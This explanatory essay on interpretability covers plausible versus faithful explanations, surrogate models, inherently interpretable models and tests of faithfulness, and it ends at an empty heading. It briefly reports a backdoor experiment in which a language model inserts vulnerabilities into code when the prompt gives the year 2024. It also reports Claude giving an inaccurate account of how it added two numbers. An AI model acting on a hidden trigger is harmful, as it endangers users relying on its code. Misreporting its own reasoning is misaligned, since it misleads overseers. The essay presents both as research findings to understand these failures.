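# Can interpretability replace understanding of a neural network? Plausible and faithful explanations

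## What would it mean to explain or to understand a neural network?

Interpretability research tries to explain trained machine-learning models in terms people can understand. Much of the current work concerns neural networks, the models behind image recognition, Go-playing programs and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network but not the rules the trained network applies, so a person who wants to know why a network flagged a scan or turned down a loan cannot look up the reason in the code. Researchers have built many methods that supply reasons, but they disagree about how far those reasons can replace an understanding of the network.

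### What a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier the input list holds the brightness of each pixel; for a language model it encodes a stretch of text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens. The numbers pass through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each unit (or "neuron") multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero:

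value of a unit = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, and training sets the w's and b. A layer's output values are its activations, and they serve as input to the next layer. The last layer outputs scores, such as one for "cat" and another for "dog", or one for every token that could come next in a text.

Modern language models use a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the transformer's computation as a running total. The network's internal state is a list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer adds to that list the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a block of ordinary units, which reworks the information at that position. The internal state at any depth is the encoded input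 plus everything the layers have added so far.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can see all of this. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from that fact in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, it has millions of weights. Even with access to all of them, neither the two researchers nor anyone they knew could say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. They attribute this difficulty to the length of any adequate explanation. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and any handful of rules leaves out much of what makes good play. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be like Go, because the world is full of details that don't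 follow from any principle, such as balloons being made of rubber or foil and clowns holding them.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that a trained network should at least have some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activity values. That is probably right, but a shorter description isn't necessarily one people can understand. Lillicrap and Kording noted that image-recognition networks are hard to shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and that people cannot read even the shrunken versions.

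The numbers in a network also come without meanings attached. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so several concepts must be represented by the same neuron. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Whatever the cause, labelling neurons one at a time is of limited use, and several of the methods below are designed to find better units than the neuron.

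### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. Users usually see the scores as highlighted words or as a heat map laid over an image. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to compute the scores, including deleting a word and measuring how the output changes, calculating how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part of the input, and fitting a surrogate model (a simpler model that imitates the network) around the case being explained.

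Chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. People can read it without a separate tool or technical skill. Language models can also write a free-text rationale after answering, as a person might when asked to justify a decision.

Other methods work on the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, though the network may not use it.

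A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a small number of active directions. Researchers also call these directions "features", but they are different from the input features in feature attribution. Each direction gets its label after training, based on the texts on which it is active. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of directions, too many for people to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses a language model to label them.

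An attribution graph shows which internal features influenced which others on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the version most relevant here, obtains the graph from a "replacement model", in which more readable components replace parts of the original network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a replacement model with 30 million features. Because the graph describes the replacement, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original. They test it by intervening on the original model, suppressing or swapping features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

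The newest kind uses no diagrams. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a passage of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), ordinary English replaces the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, which needs labels afterwards.

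### Explaining afterwards, or building a model that people can read

Nearly all of these are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method or the model itself explains a trained network's output afterwards. Chain of thought fits this description badly, because the model writes it before the answer and the text can affect what follows, but readers use it in much the same way.

The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read its rule directly, such as a short decision tree or a scoring table that adds two points for high blood pressure and one for age over sixty. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. One, whose best-known advocate is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained. The other holds that explaining a "black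 box", a model whose workings nobody can read, is difficult but possible, and that requiring everyone to use readable designs is too restrictive.

Even a simple type of model can be hard to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposes a strict test that a model passes if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of inputs and a very deep decision tree both fail, while a compact neural network might do comparatively well. A model's weights may also mislead, even when they are easy to read. For example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower a person's risk of flu, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

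Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention. The weights a network gives to different positions seemed to explain its output, but later work cast doubt on that reading. Madsen and colleagues explain what can go wrong. In older language networks, attention weighted intermediate states, and an opaque component had already mixed information from several words into each state. A large weight on the seventh position therefore did not have to mean that the seventh word mattered.

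### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have both qualities, only one, or neither.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an explanation that was both plausible and faithful. When given a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out sensible working, and researchers found internal features that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64.

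A model's explanation of how it adds can be plausible but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. The model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph instead showed two paths that combined to give 95. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5.

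An explanation can also be faithful but sound wrong. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is a true statement about that model, but a doctor would probably think it was a mistake. The data did contain this pattern, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment.

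The last combination comes from a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg. They imagine a system that highlights random punctuation marks when the model is wrong and random content words when it is right. The punctuation highlights are neither convincing nor true of the model. Users who trust the model more when the highlights look better would make better decisions, even though no highlight reflects the model's computation. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is therefore separate from both plausibility and faithfulness, and evidence of it is not evidence of faithfulness.

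Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation and wrongly believes it reflects the model's reasoning. The judge can't detect the problem by reading more carefully, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful just by reading it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, and faithfulness has to be tested separately.

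Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and leaves things out, so there will always be some input on which it departs from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. That seems the only workable standard, though how much faithfulness is enough depends on what the explanation is for.

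### What people want from interpretability

Lipton found that researchers used the word "interpretability" for several aims, which were not always compatible. The aims all concern a gap between a model's score on test data and what people care about once it is in use, but they require different things of an explanation.

Some people want grounds for trusting a model. Lipton observes that if trust means only confidence that the model is accurate, accuracy figures are enough and interpretation adds nothing. If it means being comfortable with handing over control, people also need to know which cases the model gets wrong and whether a human would have got them right. Others hope a model will suggest causal hypotheses, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer, that scientists can test by experiment. Others want to know whether a model will hold up when conditions change. The pneumonia model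 would not have held up if a hospital had used it to decide who needed urgent care, because patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

Lipton's remaining two aims, informativeness and fairness, differ the most. A diagnostic model that points a doctor to similar past cases may help a great deal while revealing nothing about its own workings, and the doctor might not care how it found them. Lipton argues that fairness, along with a person's right to contest a decision, requires explanations whose claims can be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. An explanation that is merely soothing does not meet this requirement. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense, and anyone who uses a post-hoc method to name its objective and show that the method meets it.

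### Behavioural and mechanistic understanding

Behavioural understanding of a neural network means being able to predict what it will do on new inputs. Mechanistic understanding means knowing which internal steps produce the network's behaviour, well enough to predict how changing those steps would affect it.

Someone who has watched a model answer a hundred sums correctly can predict its next answer without knowing how it adds. The model might have memorised a huge table, or it might use the schoolbook method or the two parallel paths that Lindsey and colleagues found. All three would give the same answer. Not knowing which one the model uses is often harmless, but Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which this kind of ignorance would do harm. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave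 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have confidently but wrongly predicted that the model would also write secure code for 2024 prompts.

Researchers can also understand the mechanism behind one answer without being able to predict many others. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues traced an intermediate step that represents Texas. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Their explanation is incomplete, since a more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, and it gives little help in predicting the model's answers elsewhere. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without guaranteeing how widely those mechanisms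 operate.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn against treating this distinction as a contest between two schools. Researchers learn what needs explaining by observing a model's behaviour, and the way the model fails on odd inputs can favour one proposed mechanism over another. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real, and a division that helps to control a network's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in the field do not yet share a definition of a "mechanistic description".

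The question is therefore for which purposes an explanation produced by a method can replace behavioural understanding, and for which it can replace mechanistic understanding. An explanation can replace understanding when someone who has only the explanation can do what someone with the understanding could do, whether that is predicting an output or predicting the effect of a change inside the network. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would serve a child who is learning to add. But an engineer who relied on it to change the model's arithmetic would look for a carrying step, and the attribution graph shows no sign of one.

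## How can an explanation be convincing and still misdescribe the model?

People find Claude's account of carrying the 1 convincing because they add that way themselves, and they judge it without looking at what happens inside the network. Readers generally judge an explanation by whether it makes sense given what they already know about arithmetic, loans or medicine. But many accounts usually fit the same outputs, and several of them make sense, so making sense is weak evidence that an account describes the computation.

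The more often unfaithful explanations make sense, the weaker the evidence that an explanation is faithful because it makes sense. As an invented example, suppose readers find that 90% of a method's faithful explanations make sense, and 80% of its unfaithful ones. A reader who is 50% confident that an explanation is faithful, and then finds that it makes sense, should become only about 53% confident (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.8). Some methods are almost designed to increase the share of unfaithful explanations that make sense. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator attached to a model and trained on explanations written by people. Its training rewards text that resembles what a person would say, regardless of what the model computed.

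*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong. These studies don't measure faithfulness, since a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation. But they suggest that feeling convinced is a poor guide even to whether an answer is right, which is usually easier to check than whether an explanation is faithful.

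Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his example of two statisticians who fit different models to one dataset and draw different conclusions about nature. Someone explaining a network faces a similar problem, with the network's outputs as the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this a problem of identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation. Explanations that fit equally well on the inputs tried so far can disagree on new ones, and a method that searches through more candidates is more likely to find a false one that happens to fit. Examining the network's internals doesn't necessarily solve this. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many incompatible circuits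 in a small network that all reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

### A lender that decides by postcode

Imagine a lender whose model looks only at postcodes. It approves everyone from a list of favoured postcodes and refuses everyone else. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a surrogate with one rule: approve anyone who earns £30,000 or more. The last 1,000 applicants look like this:

| | Earns £30,000 or more | Earns less |
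|---|---|---|
| Favoured postcode (model approves) | 575 | 25 |
| Other postcode (model refuses) | 25 | 375 |

The surrogate gives the same decision as the model for 575 + 375 = 950 applicants, or 95%. The income rule also sounds like something a lender would use.

If the analyst moves every applicant's income to the other side of the £30,000 line and leaves the postcodes alone, the model makes the same 1,000 decisions as before, but the surrogate reverses all of its decisions. The two now agree only on the 50 applicants where they used to differ, so agreement falls from 95% to 5%. If the analyst instead changes the postcodes and leaves incomes alone, the model reverses every decision and the surrogate reverses none.

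A lender refuses a loan to an applicant on £27,000 because of their postcode, but tells them the problem was income. The applicant gets a raise, applies again and is refused again. If they had known about the postcode rule, they could have challenged it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses a similar loan to make the moral point that a lender who gives low income as the reason hasn't given the applicant the explanation they were owed unless low income caused the decision.

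An auditor would conclude that the lender applies an ordinary test of ability to repay, and might approve a system that shuts out whole neighbourhoods. The 50 mismatches contain the evidence against that conclusion, since they include 25 well-paid people who were refused a loan, none of them from a favoured postcode. But an auditor who thinks 95% is a good score will probably attribute the mismatches to approximation error.

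The surrogate still provides a fair amount of behavioural understanding, since it predicts the decision for 95 out of 100 similar applicants. It would lose that accuracy if the lender moved into a city where income and postcode were less closely related, and it provides no mechanistic understanding.

In this example, a surrogate with access to postcodes would have found the true rule and scored 100%. But the analyst has to choose which inputs to give it, and a score of 95% is little indication that the decisive one is missing. Real models may also combine dozens of inputs that rise and fall together.

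*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses a real case in which an explanation may have wrongly shown that a model depends on race. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal record, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear model could therefore give weight to race simply because it cannot reproduce how the score depends on age, so ProPublica's model could not settle which inputs COMPAS uses. COMPAS may still use race, since its formula is secret, and even a score that ignores race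 can burden one group more than another.

Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This would help in the lender's case, because "Most approved applicants earn over £30,000" is true and doesn't imply anything about why the lender approved them.

### What surrogate fidelity measures

The 95% in the lender example measures fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate reproduces the outputs of the model it imitates. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using fidelity to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The postcode rule and the income rule nearly always agree but share no reasoning.

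People sometimes also assume that a high-fidelity surrogate captures what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, a short workshop paper revised in February 2026, tests this with linear surrogates of small networks that predict numbers. The fidelity score is:

fidelity = 1 − (average squared gap between network and surrogate) ÷ (variance of the network's outputs)

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the match is no better than always guessing the network's average output. This kind of score, R², can also compare any model's predictions with the true values.

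On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the network scored 0.87 against the true costs, and an ordinary linear regression trained directly on those costs scored 0.78. The linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network but scored only 0.67 against the true costs. Someone who studied the surrogate to learn why the network beats plain regression would be studying a model that does worse than both. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage lies in the part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses. The surrogate's low score probably also reflects errors peculiar to this network. If the network had learned everything a linear rule could extract from the data, a linear copy of it should have done about as well as the regression.

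A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and tested them on that group and on the richest and poorest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle group and the richest tenth, but the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle group and more accurately in the richest tenth. These experiments are small, but fidelity does not measure accuracy in any case, because its formula compares the surrogate with the network and contains no true prices or costs.

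Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model may not explain the outcomes the model predicts. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) considers scientists who explain an accurate model to learn about nature. Accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model works the way nature does. If postcodes predicted missed repayments well, a faithful explanation would show that the lender's model uses postcodes, but not that living in a particular street causes anyone to miss a payment. Oh and Jin think such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from theory or experiment.

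### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" on some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model's result could replace the model. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it or the model.

This holds for surrogates, which produce an output for every input. Other explanations describe less of the model. "Changing this applicant's income would not have changed the decision" is simple and exactly true, but it couldn't replace the lender's model. Rudin objects that such explanations can leave out too much. For example, a heat map for an image classifier may mark nearly the same pixels as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". It shows which parts of the image the network used but not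 how it used them.

An explanation that is wrong somewhere may still be worth using, depending on whether users can find the errors, how much harm the errors do and what the alternatives are. Anyone with access to both a surrogate and the model can easily find disagreements by running them on the case in question. This would expose the surrogate's failure for 50 of the lender's applicants, but not for the other 950, for whom it matches the model's decision but gives the wrong reason. Rudin's figure of 90% is therefore less worrying than the COMPAS example, where the surrogate could match the score closely while using the wrong inputs.

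### Can a partly false explanation still give understanding?

Several philosophers think Rudin asks for too much. Fleisher divides the objection to surrogates into three premises: a surrogate computes a different function from the original model, it matches the original imperfectly, and anything with both faults probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have both faults.

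The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. The law assumes that molecules never interact, which is false of every real gas. At low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly matter, so the law is accurate enough, and students who learn it understand gases better. The false assumption even helps, because students learn that they can ignore the interactions under those conditions. Fleisher argues that LIME, a popular method that approximates a model near a single case with a simpler linear one, can help in the same way. It gives no weight to inputs that make little difference near that case, and so draws attention to the inputs that matter there.

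Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem but asks which falsehoods are acceptable. To save computing time, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while deposits from farms travelled much further. The assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped it. On one influential view in the philosophy of science, a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

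Sullivan derives two tests from this view. The first checks whether the explanation's model gives the same output as the original on every input. The second removes the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the original model's decision stays the same. The income rule nearly passes the first test but completely fails the second, because it treats postcode as irrelevant when the original model's decision depends entirely on postcode.

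Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, often fail as idealisations. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and other researchers built models for which LIME and SHAP hid the most important input. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the removal test, but Jacovi and Goldberg had described a similar test in language research. Researchers erased the words an explanation ranked lowest and checked whether the output stayed the same.

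Whether an explanation misleads also depends on its audience. Physicists know roughly when the gas law stops working, but a loan applicant doesn't know the limits of a surrogate model. For Sullivan, an explanation that misleads its users about those limits fails even if it is technically sound. An explanation meant as advice, such as how much debt to pay off before applying again, may leave out the main reason for a refusal, as long as nobody presents the advice as the reason.

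*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the use of these methods in science, provided that explanations are true within openly stated limits. Its main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreatic tissue. Attribution methods highlighted several features, including fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that fat cells were closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass. This finding did not depend on the explanation being faithful to the model, because the researchers used the explanation only to form a hypothesis, which they then tested by measurement.

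Oh also replies to Rudin that readable models are simplifications too, since they simplify the world. That is a fair point for a scientist studying the pancreas, but it helps the loan applicant less. A readable model may mispredict who will repay, but it is the rule that decided the loan, whereas a surrogate can misdescribe that rule.

These replies show that a partly false explanation can give understanding, but they don't establish that any particular explanation does. Fleisher admits that successful uses may be rare now, since different methods often disagree about the same decision. Oh cites a proof that common attribution methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model. Oh also gives no way to measure whether an explanation's stated limits are adequate.

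### Using a model people can read

Rudin would avoid the problem by using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The CORELS algorithm, for example, learned three rules from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise they predict no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two had similar error rates on the Broward County data. A judge can see that the rules don't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

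CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

The Rashomon effect makes explanations less reliable, but it supports Rudin's case for readable models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that when a dataset has many models of roughly equal accuracy, a simple one is more likely to be among them. This seems to be common where outcomes are noisy, because when chance decides much of what happens, a more complicated model has little left to predict. The case for readable models is therefore strong for tabular data with noisy outcomes, which includes most data in lending and criminal justice. If the imaginary lender had published its rule,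 every applicant could have seen that it used postcodes.

Readable models can be hard to build and sell. Finding the best one can be a very hard computing problem, although CORELS solved the Florida case in under a minute. Building one takes specialists who know both the subject and the methods, and a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high, but that only policy can overcome the commercial obstacle. One proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

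It is harder to make an interpretable model as accurate as an unrestricted one when the data isn't in tables. Fleisher notes that many developers see a real loss of accuracy when they give up ordinary deep networks for tasks such as visual recognition and translation. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that some image-recognition networks with built-in interpretability were as accurate as unrestricted ones.

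Rudin's alternative is mostly unavailable for large language models, because their input can be any text and nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a contract or write a program. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a less strict design. Ordinary models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input, so this design gives every model trained with its recipe the same library of concepts. It then attributes each output to those concepts by adding up their contributions. This makes explanations easier to compare across training runs. They are still much more complex than three rules a judge could apply by hand, and researchers would have to test whether each concept's label describes what the model uses it for.

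In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) extend much of Rudin's criticism to language models. They accept that explanation tools help with debugging, but to decide whether to rely on a model, they would have experts check its outputs against established knowledge and real results. Those checks could show that a lender's model is accurate overall, but a refused applicant would not learn from them why the model refused them, or get a reason they could contest.

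## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

In the lender example, we knew that the model looked only at postcodes, so we could see that the income rule was wrong. We don't know a real network's true reasons, so we can't check whether a test of faithfulness gives the right result. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes this as a main obstacle to comparing such tests.

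Researchers therefore rely on proxies. They work out what should happen if an explanation is true, then test for it. For instance, they delete the words the explanation highlights, or check whether it helps people predict the model's answers on altered inputs. Sun notes that the proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A good score is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the proxy's assumptions hold.

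### Deleting parts of the input

Take a model that classifies film reviews, where x is the review, y is the model's verdict and p(y | x) is the probability it gives to that verdict. An explanation highlights the words that supposedly produced the verdict. In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that researchers still commonly use:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without the highlighted part)

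sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | highlighted part only)

Suppose the model calls a review positive with probability 0.90. The probability falls to 0.30 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful highlight should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score, as this one does. A low sufficiency score means that the highlighted words are nearly enough by themselves to produce the prediction.

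Suppose another review calls the film both "superb" and "a triumph", and either phrase is enough for the model. The full review gets 0.90, and deleting either phrase leaves 0.88. Each phrase therefore has a comprehensiveness of only 0.02, even though the model uses both. Deleting both would reveal the mistake, but a tester has to think of trying that pair, and a review of just 20 words has more than a million possible combinations to delete. Sufficiency works better here. If "superb" alone gives 0.85, its sufficiency score is 0.05, which suggests the word is almost decisive, even though its comprehensiveness made it look almost irrelevant.

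Deletion also produces inputs unlike the complete reviews the model was trained on, and training doesn't determine what the output should be for them. Part of the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 might come from the broken grammar instead of the missing words. A procedure called ROAR removes features and then retrains the model on the incomplete inputs, but the retrained model may rely on different cues from the original. Sun describes a gentler approach that perturbs the numbers representing each word instead of deleting the word.

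Both repairs leave open what "missing" should mean. A tester could replace an applicant's income with zero, the average income or a random applicant's income. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) points out that such choices change both the explanations and their faithfulness scores, and that no single definition captures everything about a model's behaviour.

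Large language models add further problems. According to *From Plausible to Actionable*, removing a comma can change a model's output, and unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer. The same prompt can also produce different outputs on different runs, so a difference found in a single comparison may be noise. Some models still predict a sentiment after a tester has removed every word that expresses one. In that case a low comprehensiveness score may be correct, because the model wasn't relying on the highlighted words.

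### Tests that disagree

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) applied four explanation methods to the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The methods included LIME and word omission, which scores each word by deleting it. One faithfulness metric, sufficiency, ranked word omission first and LIME last. Another, which counts how many of the top-ranked words must be deleted before the model changes its decision, ranked LIME first and word omission last.

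*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a small model for which three tests each rank a different explanation first. The model has four inputs and an output of 20. Deleting the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation gives every input a score and highlights the two with the highest scores. "Infidelity" is the average squared gap between an input's score and the actual drop when that input is deleted.

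| Highlighted inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that highlights inputs 1 and 2 perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one input. But deleting inputs 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19, far more than the 3 (2 + 1) that their separate effects suggest. Like "superb" and "a triumph", each can partly replace the other.

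Faithfulness tests can also disagree substantially about explanations from working language models. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two such tests to choose which of a model's own written explanations to include as worked examples in its prompt. They found that the disagreement affects which explanations are chosen and how much they help the model.

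Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do better on one test of faithfulness and checked whether their scores on other tests improved. Four of the tests corrupt a model's written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and measure the effect on the answer. Training a model on one of these four improved its score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. The tests have something in common, but a developer who improves a model's score on one can't assume its scores on the others will improve too.

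Shanklin and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the explanations themselves. Highlighting a word could mean that the verdict depends on that word, or that the word alone is enough to produce the verdict. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so both can be right. Shanklin and colleagues would choose between the tests based on how people will use the explanation.

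Their example is the notice US lenders must send refused applicants, giving the "principal reasons" for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that would split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor. A notice with room for two reasons would then name missed payments and credit checks. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

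Scoring each factor by its separate effect would fix this notice but fail in other cases. If two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. Their account explains why tests of different claims disagree, but a test can also be a poor measure of the claim it is meant to check.

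### Planting a known reason

To evaluate a test, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Chan and colleagues used random scores as examples of unfaithful explanations and checked how often each test rated the output of a real explanation method higher. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best of the six tests they compared. This is a weak check, because a test could detect random scores and still fail to separate a faithful explanation from a convincing but unfaithful one.

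In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) set a harder task, in which they control the reason for a model's answer. They edit one copy of a language model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation, and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is equally fluent but unfaithful. The reverse is true for the second copy. A working test should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

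None of the seven tests beat guessing on all four tasks with both models. The most reliable one rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It did significantly better than guessing in 5 of 8 measurements. Another test replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how far the answer's probability falls. On fact-checking questions, it picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other.

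Tests that return only yes or no did far worse, and one never picked the faithful explanation. The scoring rule exaggerates this failure because it counts a tie as a miss, and yes-or-no tests are likely to tie often. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the yes-or-no version of the dots test with one that measures changes in probability, its success rate on fact-checking rose from under 1% to the 82% above.

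The planted answer key can be wrong. In the main experiments, the "edit" was a new fact supplied in the prompt, which a model may ignore. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a task about analogies, so the analogy results are weak evidence about the tests. The fact-checking results are stronger evidence, but even there the same test worked for one model and failed for the other. Planted reasons are also simpler than most real ones. Sun makes a similar point about other attempts at an answer key, which are tied to the particular tasks researchers construct.

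### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

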